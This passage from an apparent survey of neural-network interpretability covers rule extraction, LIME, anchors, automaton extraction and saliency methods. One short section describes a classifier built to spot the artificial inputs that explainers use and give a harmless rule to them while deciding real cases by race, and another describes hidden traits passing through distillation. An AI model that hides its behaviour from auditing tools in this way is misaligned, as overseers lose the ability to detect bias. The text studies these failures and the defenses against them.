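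Craven and Shavlik pointed out that TREPAN could also explain other opaque classifiers, because it needs only a classifier's answers to queries. El Mekkaoui and colleagues compare this portability to what researchers now call model-agnostic explanation.

### Proving a rule with intervals

A method that queries the network might miss an exception to a rule, however many queries it makes. If a rule fails on one input in a million, 1,000 random queries will miss the failure 99.9 per cent of the time. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun developed validity interval analysis, which can prove that a rule has no exceptions. It uses the network's weights, so it is not purely a query method, but like TREPAN it produces rules that link inputs directly to outputs.

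The method gives each unit an interval that its activation must lie in. To test the rule "if a and b, then yes" on the example unit, it fixes a and b at 1 and allows c any value from 0 to 1. The total then lies between 2 and 6, and the output between 0.881 and 0.998. The method next assumes that the rule is false, which would require an output of 0.5 or less, and finds that no output satisfies both conditions. This proves the rule for every value of c. The proof also works if a and b may lie anywhere from 0.8 to 1, because the lowest possible total is 3.2 + 3.2 − 6 = 0.4, which still gives an output above 0.5. Queries alone could not prove this, because there are infinitely many possible inputs.

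Gallant had also propagated intervals forward through a network, but this can make the intervals too wide. Suppose one input x, between 0 and 1, feeds two hidden units with outputs sigmoid(4x − 2) and sigmoid(2 − 4x). The two outputs always add up to 1. Forward propagation only establishes that each lies between 0.12 and 0.88, which gives a lower bound of 0.24 for their sum, so the method cannot confirm that the sum is above 0.5.

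Thrun's method also works backwards. If the sum were 0.5 or less, neither hidden output could exceed 0.38, because the other is at least 0.12. Then x would have to be below 0.38 for the first unit and above 0.62 for the second. It cannot be both, so the sum must be above 0.5. In larger networks, Thrun tightened the intervals one at a time using linear programming, a standard procedure for finding the highest or lowest value of a sum under linear constraints.

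He tested the method on a network with five hidden units, trained on 8,192 examples to predict a robot arm's position from its joint angles. The rules had to separate safe positions from those in which the arm would hit the table. Starting from a random position, the program widened the allowed range of each angle as long as it could still prove the rule. One rule stated that the arm was safe if the second joint's angle was at most 90.5 degrees and the third's at most 27.3. It covered 17.1 per cent of all possible positions.

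Few rules were as general as this one. The first ten covered 30.2 per cent of the positions, the first hundred 47.8 per cent, and the first ten thousand 84.4 per cent. The boundary between safe and unsafe was curved, so rules made of straight-sided ranges had to cover smaller and smaller regions near it, where an operator would most need them. The method could also fail to prove rules that were correct, because it analysed each layer separately. Thrun wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that compact rules would ever describe every network accurately.

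Modern tools for verifying neural networks also propagate bounds from layer to layer. One of them, α,β-CROWN, has repeatedly won the annual competition for such tools. These tools usually check a property an engineer has specified, such as that a small change to an image will not change its class, and do not produce a readable account of the network. They therefore serve Diederich's aim of verifying networks better than his aim of explaining them to users.

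### Explaining one prediction at a time

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME fits a surrogate model to a classifier's outputs, as TREPAN does, but only near the input whose prediction the user wants explained. A simple model may be accurate there even if it would be very inaccurate for the whole network, because a curved boundary looks nearly straight from close up.

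For an input x and a classifier f, the explanation is the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g).

L measures how badly g matches f near x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. In the usual version g is a linear model, and

L = sum of π_x(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

over a set of altered copies z of the input. Here z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which parts of the original are still present in z. The parts are words for a text and patches of similar pixels for an image, so the explanation can use terms that a person understands even if the classifier does not work with them. Each copy has the weight π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

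To make the copies, LIME randomly removes parts of the original and has the classifier score each result. It then selects at most K parts that help to predict the scores and fits their weights by least squares. The parts with the largest weights form the explanation. In one timing test with 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a model of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds. Explaining a prediction from Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

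The example unit shows what the linear fit leaves out. If all eight inputs count equally, each coefficient is 0.439 and the intercept is −0.159:

| Active inputs | Unit's output | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | −0.159 |
| 1 | 0.119 | 0.280 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.720 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 1.159 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the linear model classifies all eight cases as the unit does, so its fidelity is perfect. But each of its outputs is off by about 0.16, and two fall outside the sigmoid's range of 0 to 1. The model also gives each active input the same effect, whereas in the unit the second active input adds 0.76 to the output and the third only 0.12.

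LIME exposed a fault in a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right on 94 per cent of new posts, so its accuracy alone gave no reason to distrust it. But LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that LIME could not explain some classifications, such as labelling a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tint, since no single patch of the image is responsible.

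### Anchors and the return to rules

Readers of a linear explanation cannot tell how far from the original input it still applies. If LIME gives "not" a positive weight in "This movie is not bad", a reader may expect the word to have a positive effect in "This movie is not very good" too. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) replaced the linear model with an if-then rule whose conditions show where it applies. For the first sentence, the rule is that a review containing "not" and "bad" is positive.

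A rule A is an anchor for an input x if x meets its conditions and

probability that f(z) = f(x), for random z that also meet A, ≥ τ.

Ribeiro and colleagues set the required precision, τ, to 0.95. A rule's coverage is the proportion of random inputs to which it applies, and the best anchor is the rule with the highest coverage among those that reach this precision.

Suppose that in the example unit, inputs a and b are on and c is off, and that the random inputs are spread evenly over the eight possible cases. An empty rule has a precision of 0.5, since half the cases give "yes". Adding "a on" raises the precision to 0.75, whereas adding "c off" would lower it to 0.25. Adding "b on" to "a on" raises it to 1, and the search stops at "if a and b, then yes", with a coverage of 0.25. Fu's search of the weights would find the same rule.

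The program has to estimate each rule's precision from samples. It spends most of its queries on the rules that are hardest to tell apart, and keeps the ten best candidates at each step in case an early choice turns out badly. Its guarantee is weaker than Thrun's, because it establishes only with high confidence that the rule holds for at least 95 per cent of the random inputs. Changing how the program generates these inputs can also change the rule. The Alan Turing Institute adds that anchors require continuous inputs to be divided into ranges, which can create arbitrary thresholds.

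Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course to predict how classifiers would behave on new cases, or to answer "I don't know". In a task about income, students who had seen one anchor made a prediction in 43.1 per cent of cases and were always right. Those who had seen one LIME explanation made a prediction in 89.2 per cent of cases, and 68.3 per cent of those predictions were right. After two explanations, predictions were right slightly more often with LIME than with anchors. In a task about rearrest after prison, about 98 per cent of predictions were right after one explanation of either kind.

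Anchors can also become too specific to be useful. In one example, a classifier gave a person a 57 per cent chance of earning over $50,000, and the anchor needed nine conditions, including age range, race and occupation. It showed little except that the case was close to the decision boundary, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggested that LIME might be more informative in such cases.

The 2016 and 2018 papers both cite Craven and Shavlik. *Anchors* presents TREPAN as an example of imitating a whole model, an approach it rejects because users cannot tell where the imitation is faithful. The researchers therefore knew of the earlier work, but the citations do not show that they got the idea of a surrogate from it.

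### Distillation

Engineers also fit one model to another's outputs to save computation. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small network to reproduce the probabilities from a larger one. These probabilities carry more information than the correct labels. For example, a 10 per cent probability that a handwritten 7 is a 1 reflects a resemblance between the two digits. But the small network is usually as hard to interpret as the large one.

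Frosst and Hinton (2017) used distillation for explanation by fitting a kind of decision tree to a network that recognised handwritten digits. The tree was right on 96.8 per cent of new digits, compared with 94.5 per cent for a tree trained on the correct labels and 99.2 per cent for the network. In Craven and Shavlik's results, too, a tree fitted to the network was more accurate than one trained on the data, but less accurate than the network.

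In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that distillation can pass on traits that a reader would not notice in the first model's answers. They made a language model favour owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to favour owls, if both had started from the same base model.

### Unstable and deceived explanations

LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same prediction can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues called the method fairly robust to this noise because copies far from the original have little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argued that users should not overlook the sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

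Using more copies reduces sampling noise but does not determine how local the explanation should be. For the example unit with all three inputs on, let D² be the number of inputs turned off in a copy. If each of the eight cases appears once, σ = 1 gives each input a coefficient of 0.37, while σ = 0.5 gives 0.14. Both fits are correct, but the narrower one mostly reflects the loss of a single input, which hardly affects the unit, while the wider one also takes account of losing two. A user who sees only the coefficients cannot tell how local the explanation is.

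Later versions of LIME choose the copies by a fixed procedure, which makes the explanation more repeatable, or report a range for each coefficient, which shows the explanation's uncertainty. Someone still has to choose the neighbourhood. In *Which LIME Should I Trust?* (2025), a survey of the many variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues still listed stability and fidelity among the method's problems.

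Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a developer could exploit the artificial copies to hide a model's bias. (SHAP is a related method based on Shapley values.) Their classifier, tested on records of criminal defendants, decided real cases by race but switched to a harmless rule whenever an input looked artificial. It could detect these inputs because altering values at random often produces unlikely combinations. As a result, LIME's explanations pointed to an irrelevant feature instead of race.

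Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) attributed the weakness to the sampling and showed that more realistic copies make the deception harder. This helps an auditor who has good data on the people the system will be used on. TREPAN would be vulnerable to the same deception because it draws each value independently. Thrun's method would avoid it because a proof covers every input in its range, but the method needs the network's weights, which an outside auditor rarely has.

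### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) objected even to surrogates built in good faith. She argued that a surrogate that matched the original perfectly would make the original unnecessary. One that agreed with it 90 per cent of the time would give a wrong explanation in one case in ten, and the person affected could not tell whether theirs was one of them.

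A surrogate can also match a model's outputs while relying on different features. Rudin's example was COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a model to its scores and concluded that the scores depended on race. Rudin argued that COMPAS might depend on age in a way their model could not represent, in which case including race in their model would merely have compensated for the poor fit.

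Cynthia Rudin recommended using a model that people can read from the start, and denied that this usually reduces accuracy when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or number of arrests. A short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as the COMPAS risk score.

In Craven and Shavlik's results, C4.5 was 13.5 percentage points less accurate than the network on heart disease, which seems to contradict Rudin. But she was relying on newer methods that search for the best small model, whereas C4.5 chooses its tests one at a time without reconsidering them. The accuracy of TREPAN's tree was within three points of the network's, so a hospital could also have used the tree instead of the network. The tree's fidelity to the network would then no longer matter, because the hospital would be using the tree to make its decisions.

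More recent evidence has made Rudin's claim about accuracy less certain. In January 2025 Hollmann and colleagues published TabPFN v2, a transformer trained on millions of artificial tables. It outperformed the leading methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows, the kind of data she had in mind. But they mainly compared it with large collections of decision trees, which are also hard to read, so the results do not show how much accuracy a carefully chosen short list of rules would lose on a particular task.

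*Anchors* had already argued that almost no rule-based system was suitable for text and images, because there are too many possible features. Rudin pointed to image networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of it with parts of training photographs. OpenAI's sparse transformers are a similar attempt for language, but they still need too much computation to be a practical replacement for the models people use.

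## Extracting state machines from recurrent networks

If-then rules can describe a network with a fixed number of inputs. A recurrent network reads strings of any length, so rules about what stands at each position would never be complete. For these networks, researchers extracted finite automata instead. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input symbol. It begins in a start state, and it accepts a string if it is in an accepting state after the last symbol. This automaton accepts strings with an even number of ones:

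| State | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Even | Odd | Yes |
| Odd | Odd | Even | No |

On the string 1101, the machine moves to Odd, Even, Even and Odd, so it rejects the string. The two rows cover strings of every length, whereas it would take 524,288 if-then rules about single positions to cover just the strings of 20 symbols.

A recurrent network computes its new hidden activations from the previous ones and the current symbol, much as an automaton computes its next state. But sigmoid activations can take any value between 0 and 1, so extracting an automaton requires deciding which activations count as the same state.

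### Hidden activations and the states of a grammar

In 1988 Servan-Schreiber and colleagues looked for such states in a simple recurrent network with three hidden units. They trained it to predict the next letter in strings from a small grammar that Reber had used in experiments on human learning. Each of the grammar's five letters occurs in two places and is followed by different letters in each, so the current letter alone was not enough to predict the next one.

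After training the network on 60,000 strings, they tested it on 70,000 random ones. A string counted as accepted if the network predicted each of its letters with an activation above 0.3. The network accepted all the grammatical strings, which made up 0.3 per cent of the total, and rejected all the others. It also made correct predictions throughout strings of more than 100 letters, although no training string had more than 30.

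Clustering the hidden activations produced main groups that matched the states of the grammar, regardless of the current letter. Each group divided further according to the path the network had taken to that state, which an ordinary automaton does not record.

*Graded State Machines* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1991), a fuller report, showed that this neat match depended on having very few hidden units. A network with 15 hidden units recognised the grammar just as well, but only two of the grammar's states had a single cluster. The others had several, depending on the preceding letter. Having only three units could also cause errors. Two of the grammar's states allow the same next letters, X or S, but lead to different letters after an X. Some three-unit networks gave these two states almost identical activations and then could not tell the first X in a string from the second.

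The record of the path could be useful. When the researchers limited strings to eight letters, TSSXXV could be followed by P or V, but TSSSXXV only by V. A network with 15 hidden units learned the difference, giving P an activation of 0.54 after the shorter sequence and 0.02 after the longer one. The researchers proposed the name "graded state machine" for a network like this, whose states have no sharp boundaries between them.

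Some of this record existed before training, which is consistent with later work on architectural bias. In a simpler version of the grammar, the untrained network's activations already differed by path. Early training almost removed these differences, and later training built up the ones needed for prediction. The path information in the trained network was therefore not just left over from its random weights.

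### Dividing the hidden space into boxes

Clusters suggest what the states might be, but they do not give a machine that someone could run. Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, described a procedure that does. They used second-order networks, in which each weight multiplies the product of a hidden activation and an input. Only one input is active at a time, so each symbol in effect has its own matrix of weights, much as it has its own column in an automaton's table. One hidden unit gives the answer at the end of the string. The extraction has five steps:

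1. Divide the range of each of the N hidden units into q equal intervals, which gives q^N boxes.
2. Make the box that contains the network's initial activations the start state.
3. Feed in each possible symbol and record which box the network moves to. A box that the search has not reached before becomes a new state.
4. Repeat this from each new state, using the activations that first reached its box, until no new boxes appear.
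5. Minimise the automaton by merging states that no further input could tell apart.

Ten hidden units and q = 2 give 1,024 boxes, but the search only deals with those it reaches.

Giles and colleagues tested the procedure on a randomly generated ten-state grammar that they had not looked at. They trained four networks on 1,000 strings, and three learned the whole set. Two of these three yielded the same ten-state automaton, one of them at three different values of q, while other values gave large automata that all differed. They guessed that the recurring automaton was the grammar, then checked and confirmed it. The networks usually misclassified under 1 per cent of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, while the automaton made no errors on strings of any length. *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks* (Watrous and Kuhn, 1991), presented at the same conference,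 demonstrated another extraction method.

An invented network with one hidden unit, h, shows how an automaton can do better than its source. The network should accept strings with an even number of ones. It starts with h = 1, accepts a string if h ends above 0.5, and updates h like this:

after a 0: h becomes sigmoid(3h − 1.6)

after a 1: h becomes sigmoid(1.6 − 3h)

With q = 2, one box lies above 0.5 and the other below. From h = 1, a 0 leads to 0.80, in the same box, and a 1 leads to 0.20, in the other. From 0.20, a 0 leads to 0.27 and a 1 to 0.73. The search has then covered both boxes, and the result is the two-state automaton that accepts strings with an even number of ones. The network itself is less reliable. Over six zeros, h drifts from 0.80 to 0.69, 0.62, 0.56, 0.52 and 0.49, so the network wrongly rejects the string. The automaton avoids this error because a 0 never changes its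 state.

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured this advantage with another random ten-state grammar. They trained 25 networks on each set of strings. The table gives the average error:

| Training strings | Network, up to 15 symbols | Automaton, up to 15 symbols | Network, 1,000 symbols | Automaton, 1,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
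| 1,000 | 0.84% | 0.01% | 4.59% | 0.02% |
| 300 | 9.74% | 3.21% | 25.89% | 12.39% |
| 100 | 38.09% | 38.19% | 47.47% | 37.38% |

The automaton's advantage was largest on long strings, where the networks' states had become unstable. Networks trained on only 100 strings had learned too little of the grammar for extraction to recover it.

Omlin and Giles chose q by starting at 2 and raising it until the automaton classified every training string correctly. This favours small automata that fit the data, which is sensible for finding a grammar but can hide the network's faults. In the invented example, if q is 20, the search reaches 13 boxes and the resulting automaton rejects six zeros, as the network does.

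### An automaton for a school reader

Giles and colleagues knew that a small automaton had generated their strings. In *Knowledge Extraction and Recurrent Neural Networks* (1998), Schellhammer, Diederich and colleagues tried extraction on English, without knowing whether a small automaton could generate it. Diederich, who had co-written the 1995 survey of rule extraction, and his colleagues argued that if-then rules were not always the best way to represent what a network had learned.

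Elman networks were trained on 106 short sentences from a primary school reader of about 1950, with each word replaced by one of ten categories, such as noun, verb or sentence boundary. The networks learned to predict the next category. A network with two hidden units was right 51 per cent of the time, and one with nine was right 69 per cent of the time. The two-unit network's activations could be plotted on a two-dimensional graph, where they formed clusters for the current category, with smaller clusters inside them for the preceding categories.

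The researchers ran the text through the nine-unit network once and collected 642 activation vectors. They grouped these with k-means clustering, which places k centres among the vectors and assigns each vector to the nearest centre. They treated each cluster as a state. If the same category led from one cluster to several others, they kept only the most frequent transition.

The six-state automaton predicted 43 per cent of the text correctly, the eight-state one 54 per cent and the 18-state one 60 per cent. A trigram model, which predicts each category from the two before it, was right 62 per cent of the time and needed only 42 rules, compared with 62 transitions for the 18-state automaton. The researchers accepted that the trigram model was more compact but considered the automaton easier to understand. In the eight-state version, for example, three different states follow a noun, depending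 on whether the noun is near the beginning, towards the end or at the end of a sentence.

They did not test this on readers. The comparison with the trigram model suggests that the automaton captured little beyond short-range word order. They also scored the automaton against the text rather than against the network's predictions, so the scores of 60 and 69 per cent show only that the two differed on at least 9 per cent of predictions, and the true figure could be much higher. In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici later extracted state machines from another network trained to predict language.

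### Kolen's objection

Keeping only the most frequent transition assumes that the rest are noise. Kolen had already argued in *Fool's Gold* that these other transitions can be a sign that the states do not exist. Two hidden vectors represent the same state, under the standard definition, only if they lead to the same outputs for all future inputs, and nearby vectors can lead to different ones.

He demonstrated this with a network of three hidden units that produced A or B at each step. He started it from a thousand points, all within 0.01 of a central point. By the seventh step some of them gave A and others B, and after 50 steps they had spread over the whole region the network could reach. An observer who divided the space into boxes, treating each box as a state, would see one state lead unpredictably to several others, although the network contained no randomness. Using smaller boxes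 would delay the points' separation but not prevent it.

Kolen also argued that the kind of machine an observer finds can depend on how they measure the system. His example was a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. At regular intervals, an observer writes "r" if the dot is on the right and "l" if it is on the left. The runs of r and l are almost equal in length, and across wheels of different speeds they can be arbitrarily long. Checking that the runs match requires counting without limit, which no finite automaton can do. If the observer divides the view into three regions instead of two, the sequences belong to a still more complex class of languages, even though the wheel's motion has not changed.

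The objection applies to some uses of extraction more than others. Kolen accepted that the network's real dynamics may not matter to an engineer who trains the network only to obtain an automaton and then discards the network. Most of the work by Giles and colleagues was of this kind. The wheel is also an imperfect comparison for a network that accepts or rejects strings, because the network's designer has fixed what counts as an answer. An observer can still divide the hidden space in many ways, but can check each resulting automaton against the network. In the invented example, six zeros are enough to show that the automaton from q = 20 describes the network better than the one from q = 2.

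Some networks, however, have no finite automaton that describes them exactly. In *Representation Beyond Finite States*, Wiles, Blair and Bodén described recurrent networks that learn to process languages no finite automaton can recognize.

### Learning the automaton from the network's answers

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) checked the automaton against the network during extraction. They used L\*, Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning an automaton from a teacher, with the network as the teacher. The teacher must determine whether a given string belongs to the language and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies.

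L\* treats two strings as leading to the same state until it finds a continuation after which the teacher's answers differ. Kolen had insisted on this definition of a state, which L\* applies to the continuations tried so far. With the invented network, L\* would find that the empty string is accepted and 1 is rejected, so it needs at least two states. The answers for 0, 10 and 11 fit those two, so it would propose the automaton for even numbers of ones. The string of six zeros is a counterexample and would force it to add states.

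The network can classify any string, but nobody can test a proposed automaton on all strings. Weiss and colleagues therefore searched for counterexamples with a second, rougher automaton, which they built by exploring regions of the hidden space as Omlin and Giles had described. At first a single region covers the whole space. Suppose two strings end in the same region but in different states of the L\* automaton. Some continuation then leads the L\* automaton to classify the two strings differently, while the rougher automaton classifies them the same way. The program adds this continuation to both strings and runs them through the network. If the network classifies either one differently from the L\* automaton, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise the region was too coarse, and the program splits it.

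On a common benchmark of seven small languages, the method recovered the correct automaton from each network in under two seconds. For random ten-state grammars and networks with up to 500 units per hidden layer, the automata agreed with the networks on at least 99.8 per cent of test strings, including strings of 1,000 symbols. Weiss and colleagues also tried the older method on the same networks with q = 2, which gave even the smallest networks 2^50 boxes. It had not finished after 1,000 seconds and had often produced more than 60,000 states.

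The counterexamples were useful even without a finished automaton. One LSTM had learned to recognise simple email addresses and was right on all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that the network also accepted "5x.nem", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. Finding such faults is close to what Diederich had wanted from transparency. The extraction did not finish for this network, and its last complete proposal had 134 states and did little better than guessing on the training strings.

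The method answers part of Kolen's objection, because nobody has to fix the number of regions in advance and every state in the final automaton is based on strings that the network has classified. But agreement between the two automata does not prove that either matches the network, and Weiss and colleagues offered no such guarantee. If no small automaton describes the network's behaviour, the result depends on the time limit the observer chooses. They trained two networks to recognise balanced brackets, a language that no finite automaton can handle at unlimited depth. Each counterexample added one more level of nesting to the automaton that L\* built, and the automata had reached eight levels when the 400 seconds ran out.

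Wang, Zhang and colleagues, including Giles, returned to second-order networks in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), and named credit scoring and medical diagnosis as fields that may require validation before a model is used. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022), Merrill and Tsilivis extracted faithful automata for all seven benchmark languages by merging states, and found that using more data during extraction helped.

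### Testing transformers against a known automaton

A transformer does not carry a single state vector from one symbol to the next, so there is no obvious space to divide into boxes. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) started from a known automaton and tested whether a transformer behaved as if it had learned it. They trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The street map acts as an automaton whose states are 4,580 intersections and whose symbols are directions such as "east".

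The transformers did well on the usual tests of whether they had learned the map. Nearly all the turns they predicted were possible, they usually found the shortest route, and their internal representations appeared to encode the current location. Vafa and colleagues showed why valid next steps are weak evidence, using a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A model that always gives every column the same probability uses no information about the board. Yet if each column can hold 1,000 discs, the model's next move is legal in more than 99 per cent of positions, because full columns are rare. A test of only the next letter would also have missed the error in the three-unit networks that failed to distinguish two states that allow the same next letters.

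Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations, with two tests:

- **Compression:** if two sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both. Two routes to the same corner must leave the same streets open.
- **Distinction:** if two sequences lead to different states, the model should allow some continuation after one and not after the other, and it should be one that really separates the states.

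The Connect Four model fails the second test completely because it allows any move after any sequence. The taxi transformers also did badly. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by a transformer's routes, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. The transformers' route planning broke down when the researchers added detours. Models trained on the board game Othello and on logic puzzles showed similar inconsistencies. Someone who knew only that the taxi transformers' activations encoded the current location could easily have concluded that the transformers contained an accurate map.

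A language model gives every continuation at least a tiny probability, so for these tests the researchers had to set a threshold below which a continuation counted as forbidden, and they tried several. The averages give every state equal weight, including intersections that taxis seldom pass. Above all, the method needs the correct automaton in advance. A street map or the rules of a board game can provide one, but Schellhammer and colleagues had no such automaton for their school reader.

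## Using derivatives to find which inputs matter

Rules, trees and automata describe what a network does over a whole range of inputs, whereas a derivative measures only how fast the output would change if one input rose slightly and the others stayed the same. Backpropagation already does most of the calculation, and continuing it one step further, back to the inputs, gives the derivative for each input.

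For a network with one hidden layer and a plain sum at the output, the derivative for input i is

∂y/∂xᵢ = sum over hidden units j of vⱼ × hⱼ(1 − hⱼ) × wⱼᵢ,

where wⱼᵢ is the weight from the input to hidden unit j, hⱼ is the unit's activation, vⱼ is its outgoing weight, and hⱼ(1 − hⱼ) is the slope of its sigmoid. The example unit has no hidden layer, so its derivative is just 4y(1 − y), the same for a, b and c:

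| Active inputs | Output | Derivative for each input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.119 | 0.420 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.420 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.010 |

The average over the eight possible cases is 0.317. The derivative is largest when one or two inputs are active and a single change can reverse the unit's yes-or-no output.

### Sensitivity analysis of a nuclear plant

Guo and Uhrig (1992), in *Use of Artificial Neural Networks to Analyze Nuclear Power Plant Performance*, modelled the Tennessee Valley Authority's Sequoyah plant. Its heat rate kept changing, which could reduce its output by some megawatts. According to Uhrig, in *Use of Neural Networks in the Operation of Nuclear Power Plants*, the data were about 60 weekly readings of about 30 variables. A self-organising network, which sorts data into groups without labels, first clustered the readings, and a second network learned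 from the cluster centres. The averaged derivatives of the heat rate with respect to the inputs were meant to show the utility which improvements would be most cost-effective.

The network's heat rates were usually within 0.1 per cent of the measured values on the readings that had supplied its training data, and within 0.5 per cent on readings from the plant's second, very similar unit. This is good evidence that the predictions were accurate, but weaker evidence that the derivatives were. Suppose the true relationship is y = x and a model computes x + 0.001 sin(1000x). The model is never wrong by more than 0.001, yet its derivative swings between 0 and 2 when it should always be 1. Sigmoid networks are usually smoother than this, but with 60 readings of 30 variables, many networks could fit equally well and rank the inputs differently. If two measurements always rose together that year,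 no one could tell from the data which of them mattered.

In *NeuralSens* (2020), Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz presented software for the method and claimed that the derivatives will be the same however the network was trained, provided it predicts accurately enough. Hashem's experiment with a sinusoidal function, where the derivatives were less precise than the function, suggests that the required accuracy can be high. Pizarroso and colleagues also warned that inputs need a common scale. The derivative with respect to a length is a thousand times smaller when the length is measured in millimetres than in metres.

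### Importance from the weights alone

In 1991 Garson proposed a measure that needs neither data nor derivatives. For each hidden unit, it takes an input's share of the total size of the incoming weights and multiplies it by the size of the outgoing weight:

Iᵢ = sum over hidden units j of |vⱼ| × |wⱼᵢ| / (sum over all inputs k of |wⱼₖ|).

Dividing each result by the total for all inputs turns the scores into percentages.

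Garson's measure ignores the signs of the weights, so it can rank a useless input first. Suppose input a feeds two hidden units with the same weight, 3, and the same bias, and their outgoing weights are 1 and −1. The two units' contributions always cancel, so input a has no effect on the output. Input b feeds a third unit with a weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 1. The measure assigns 67 per cent of the importance to input a and 33 per cent to input b.

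Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, recommended adding up the products wⱼᵢ × vⱼ with their signs, which gives 0 for a and 3 for b. They tested this connection-weight approach on simulated data because an earlier comparison had used real ecological data, for which nobody knew the correct ranking. Its rankings had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ones. The other methods, including partial derivatives, scored between 0.28 and 0.74. Garson's measure, the one ecologists used most, did worst. It has stayed in use outside ecology too. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment*, for example, used it to rank six inputs to a model of biomass processing.

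If the signs are kept, an input that can push the output either way can appear not to matter. Suppose a network computes sigmoid(4x − 2) + sigmoid(−4x − 2), which is 0.88 when x is 1 or −1 and 0.24 when x is 0. The connection weights add up to 4 − 4 = 0, even though only x affects the output. The derivatives at 1 and −1 are 0.41 and −0.41, so they also average zero. Averaging their squares instead gives 0.17. But *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* (2023) pointed out that an input still gets a low average if it matters a lot in a few cases and hardly at all in the rest, and recommended examining how the derivatives are distributed.

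### From averages to single decisions

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) dropped the averaging. They explained each decision by the derivative of the predicted probability with respect to every input, calculated for that one case. They wrote that earlier work on neural networks had looked only at whole datasets and that only decision trees explained individual decisions. They overlooked Gallant's medical network, which had produced a separate rule for each consultation. They did acknowledge sensitivity analysis in statistics and its use since 1988 to explain the conclusions of expert systems, which documents a link between expert-system explanations and modern attribution.

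Their main test was a classifier that predicted whether a chemical causes DNA mutations. The classifier was a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also has derivatives, and its inputs were counts of 142 molecular substructures in each compound. Across 4,512 test compounds, the derivatives agreed with what chemists knew. Nine of ten substructures known to increase toxicity mostly had positive derivatives, and the five known to reduce it had the most negative ones.

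Individual derivatives also showed an exception that an average over all compounds would have hidden. Epoxides, a group of such substructures, generally make a compound more likely to cause mutations, but chemists had known since 1983 that they don't have this effect in steroids. For almost all the steroids containing epoxides, the derivative was just below zero.

Baehrens and colleagues also noted that derivatives can fail in the middle of a cluster. The predicted probability may be at its maximum there, so every derivative is zero even though some input separates this cluster from the others. They suggested using second derivatives, which can identify the important input but not whether raising or lowering it matters. Second derivatives are also zero if the function is completely flat.

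Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied derivatives to a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. Near a given image I₀, the score S for a class is approximately linear:

S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀.

The size of the score's derivative with respect to a pixel shows how much a small change to that pixel would change the score. In a colour image, each pixel has separate derivatives for red, green and blue, and the method uses the largest of the three in absolute value. Computing the resulting picture, called a saliency map, takes one backward pass through the network.

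They tested whether the maps showed where objects were by entering an object-location competition. Since a map might highlight only an object's most distinctive part, they started from the brightest pixels and used a standard program to extend the region to similar colours. Allowed five guesses per image, the method failed on 46.4 per cent of images, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner. This was respectable for a network trained without any information about where objects were, though the colour program contributed to the result.

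Simonyan and colleagues credited a similar technique to Baehrens and colleagues, but none of the 13 works they cited is older than 1998. The name "saliency map" was also older than their paper. Mørch and colleagues had used it in *Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps* (1995) for a method of finding which regions of brain scans mattered to a network.

### Dividing up the output

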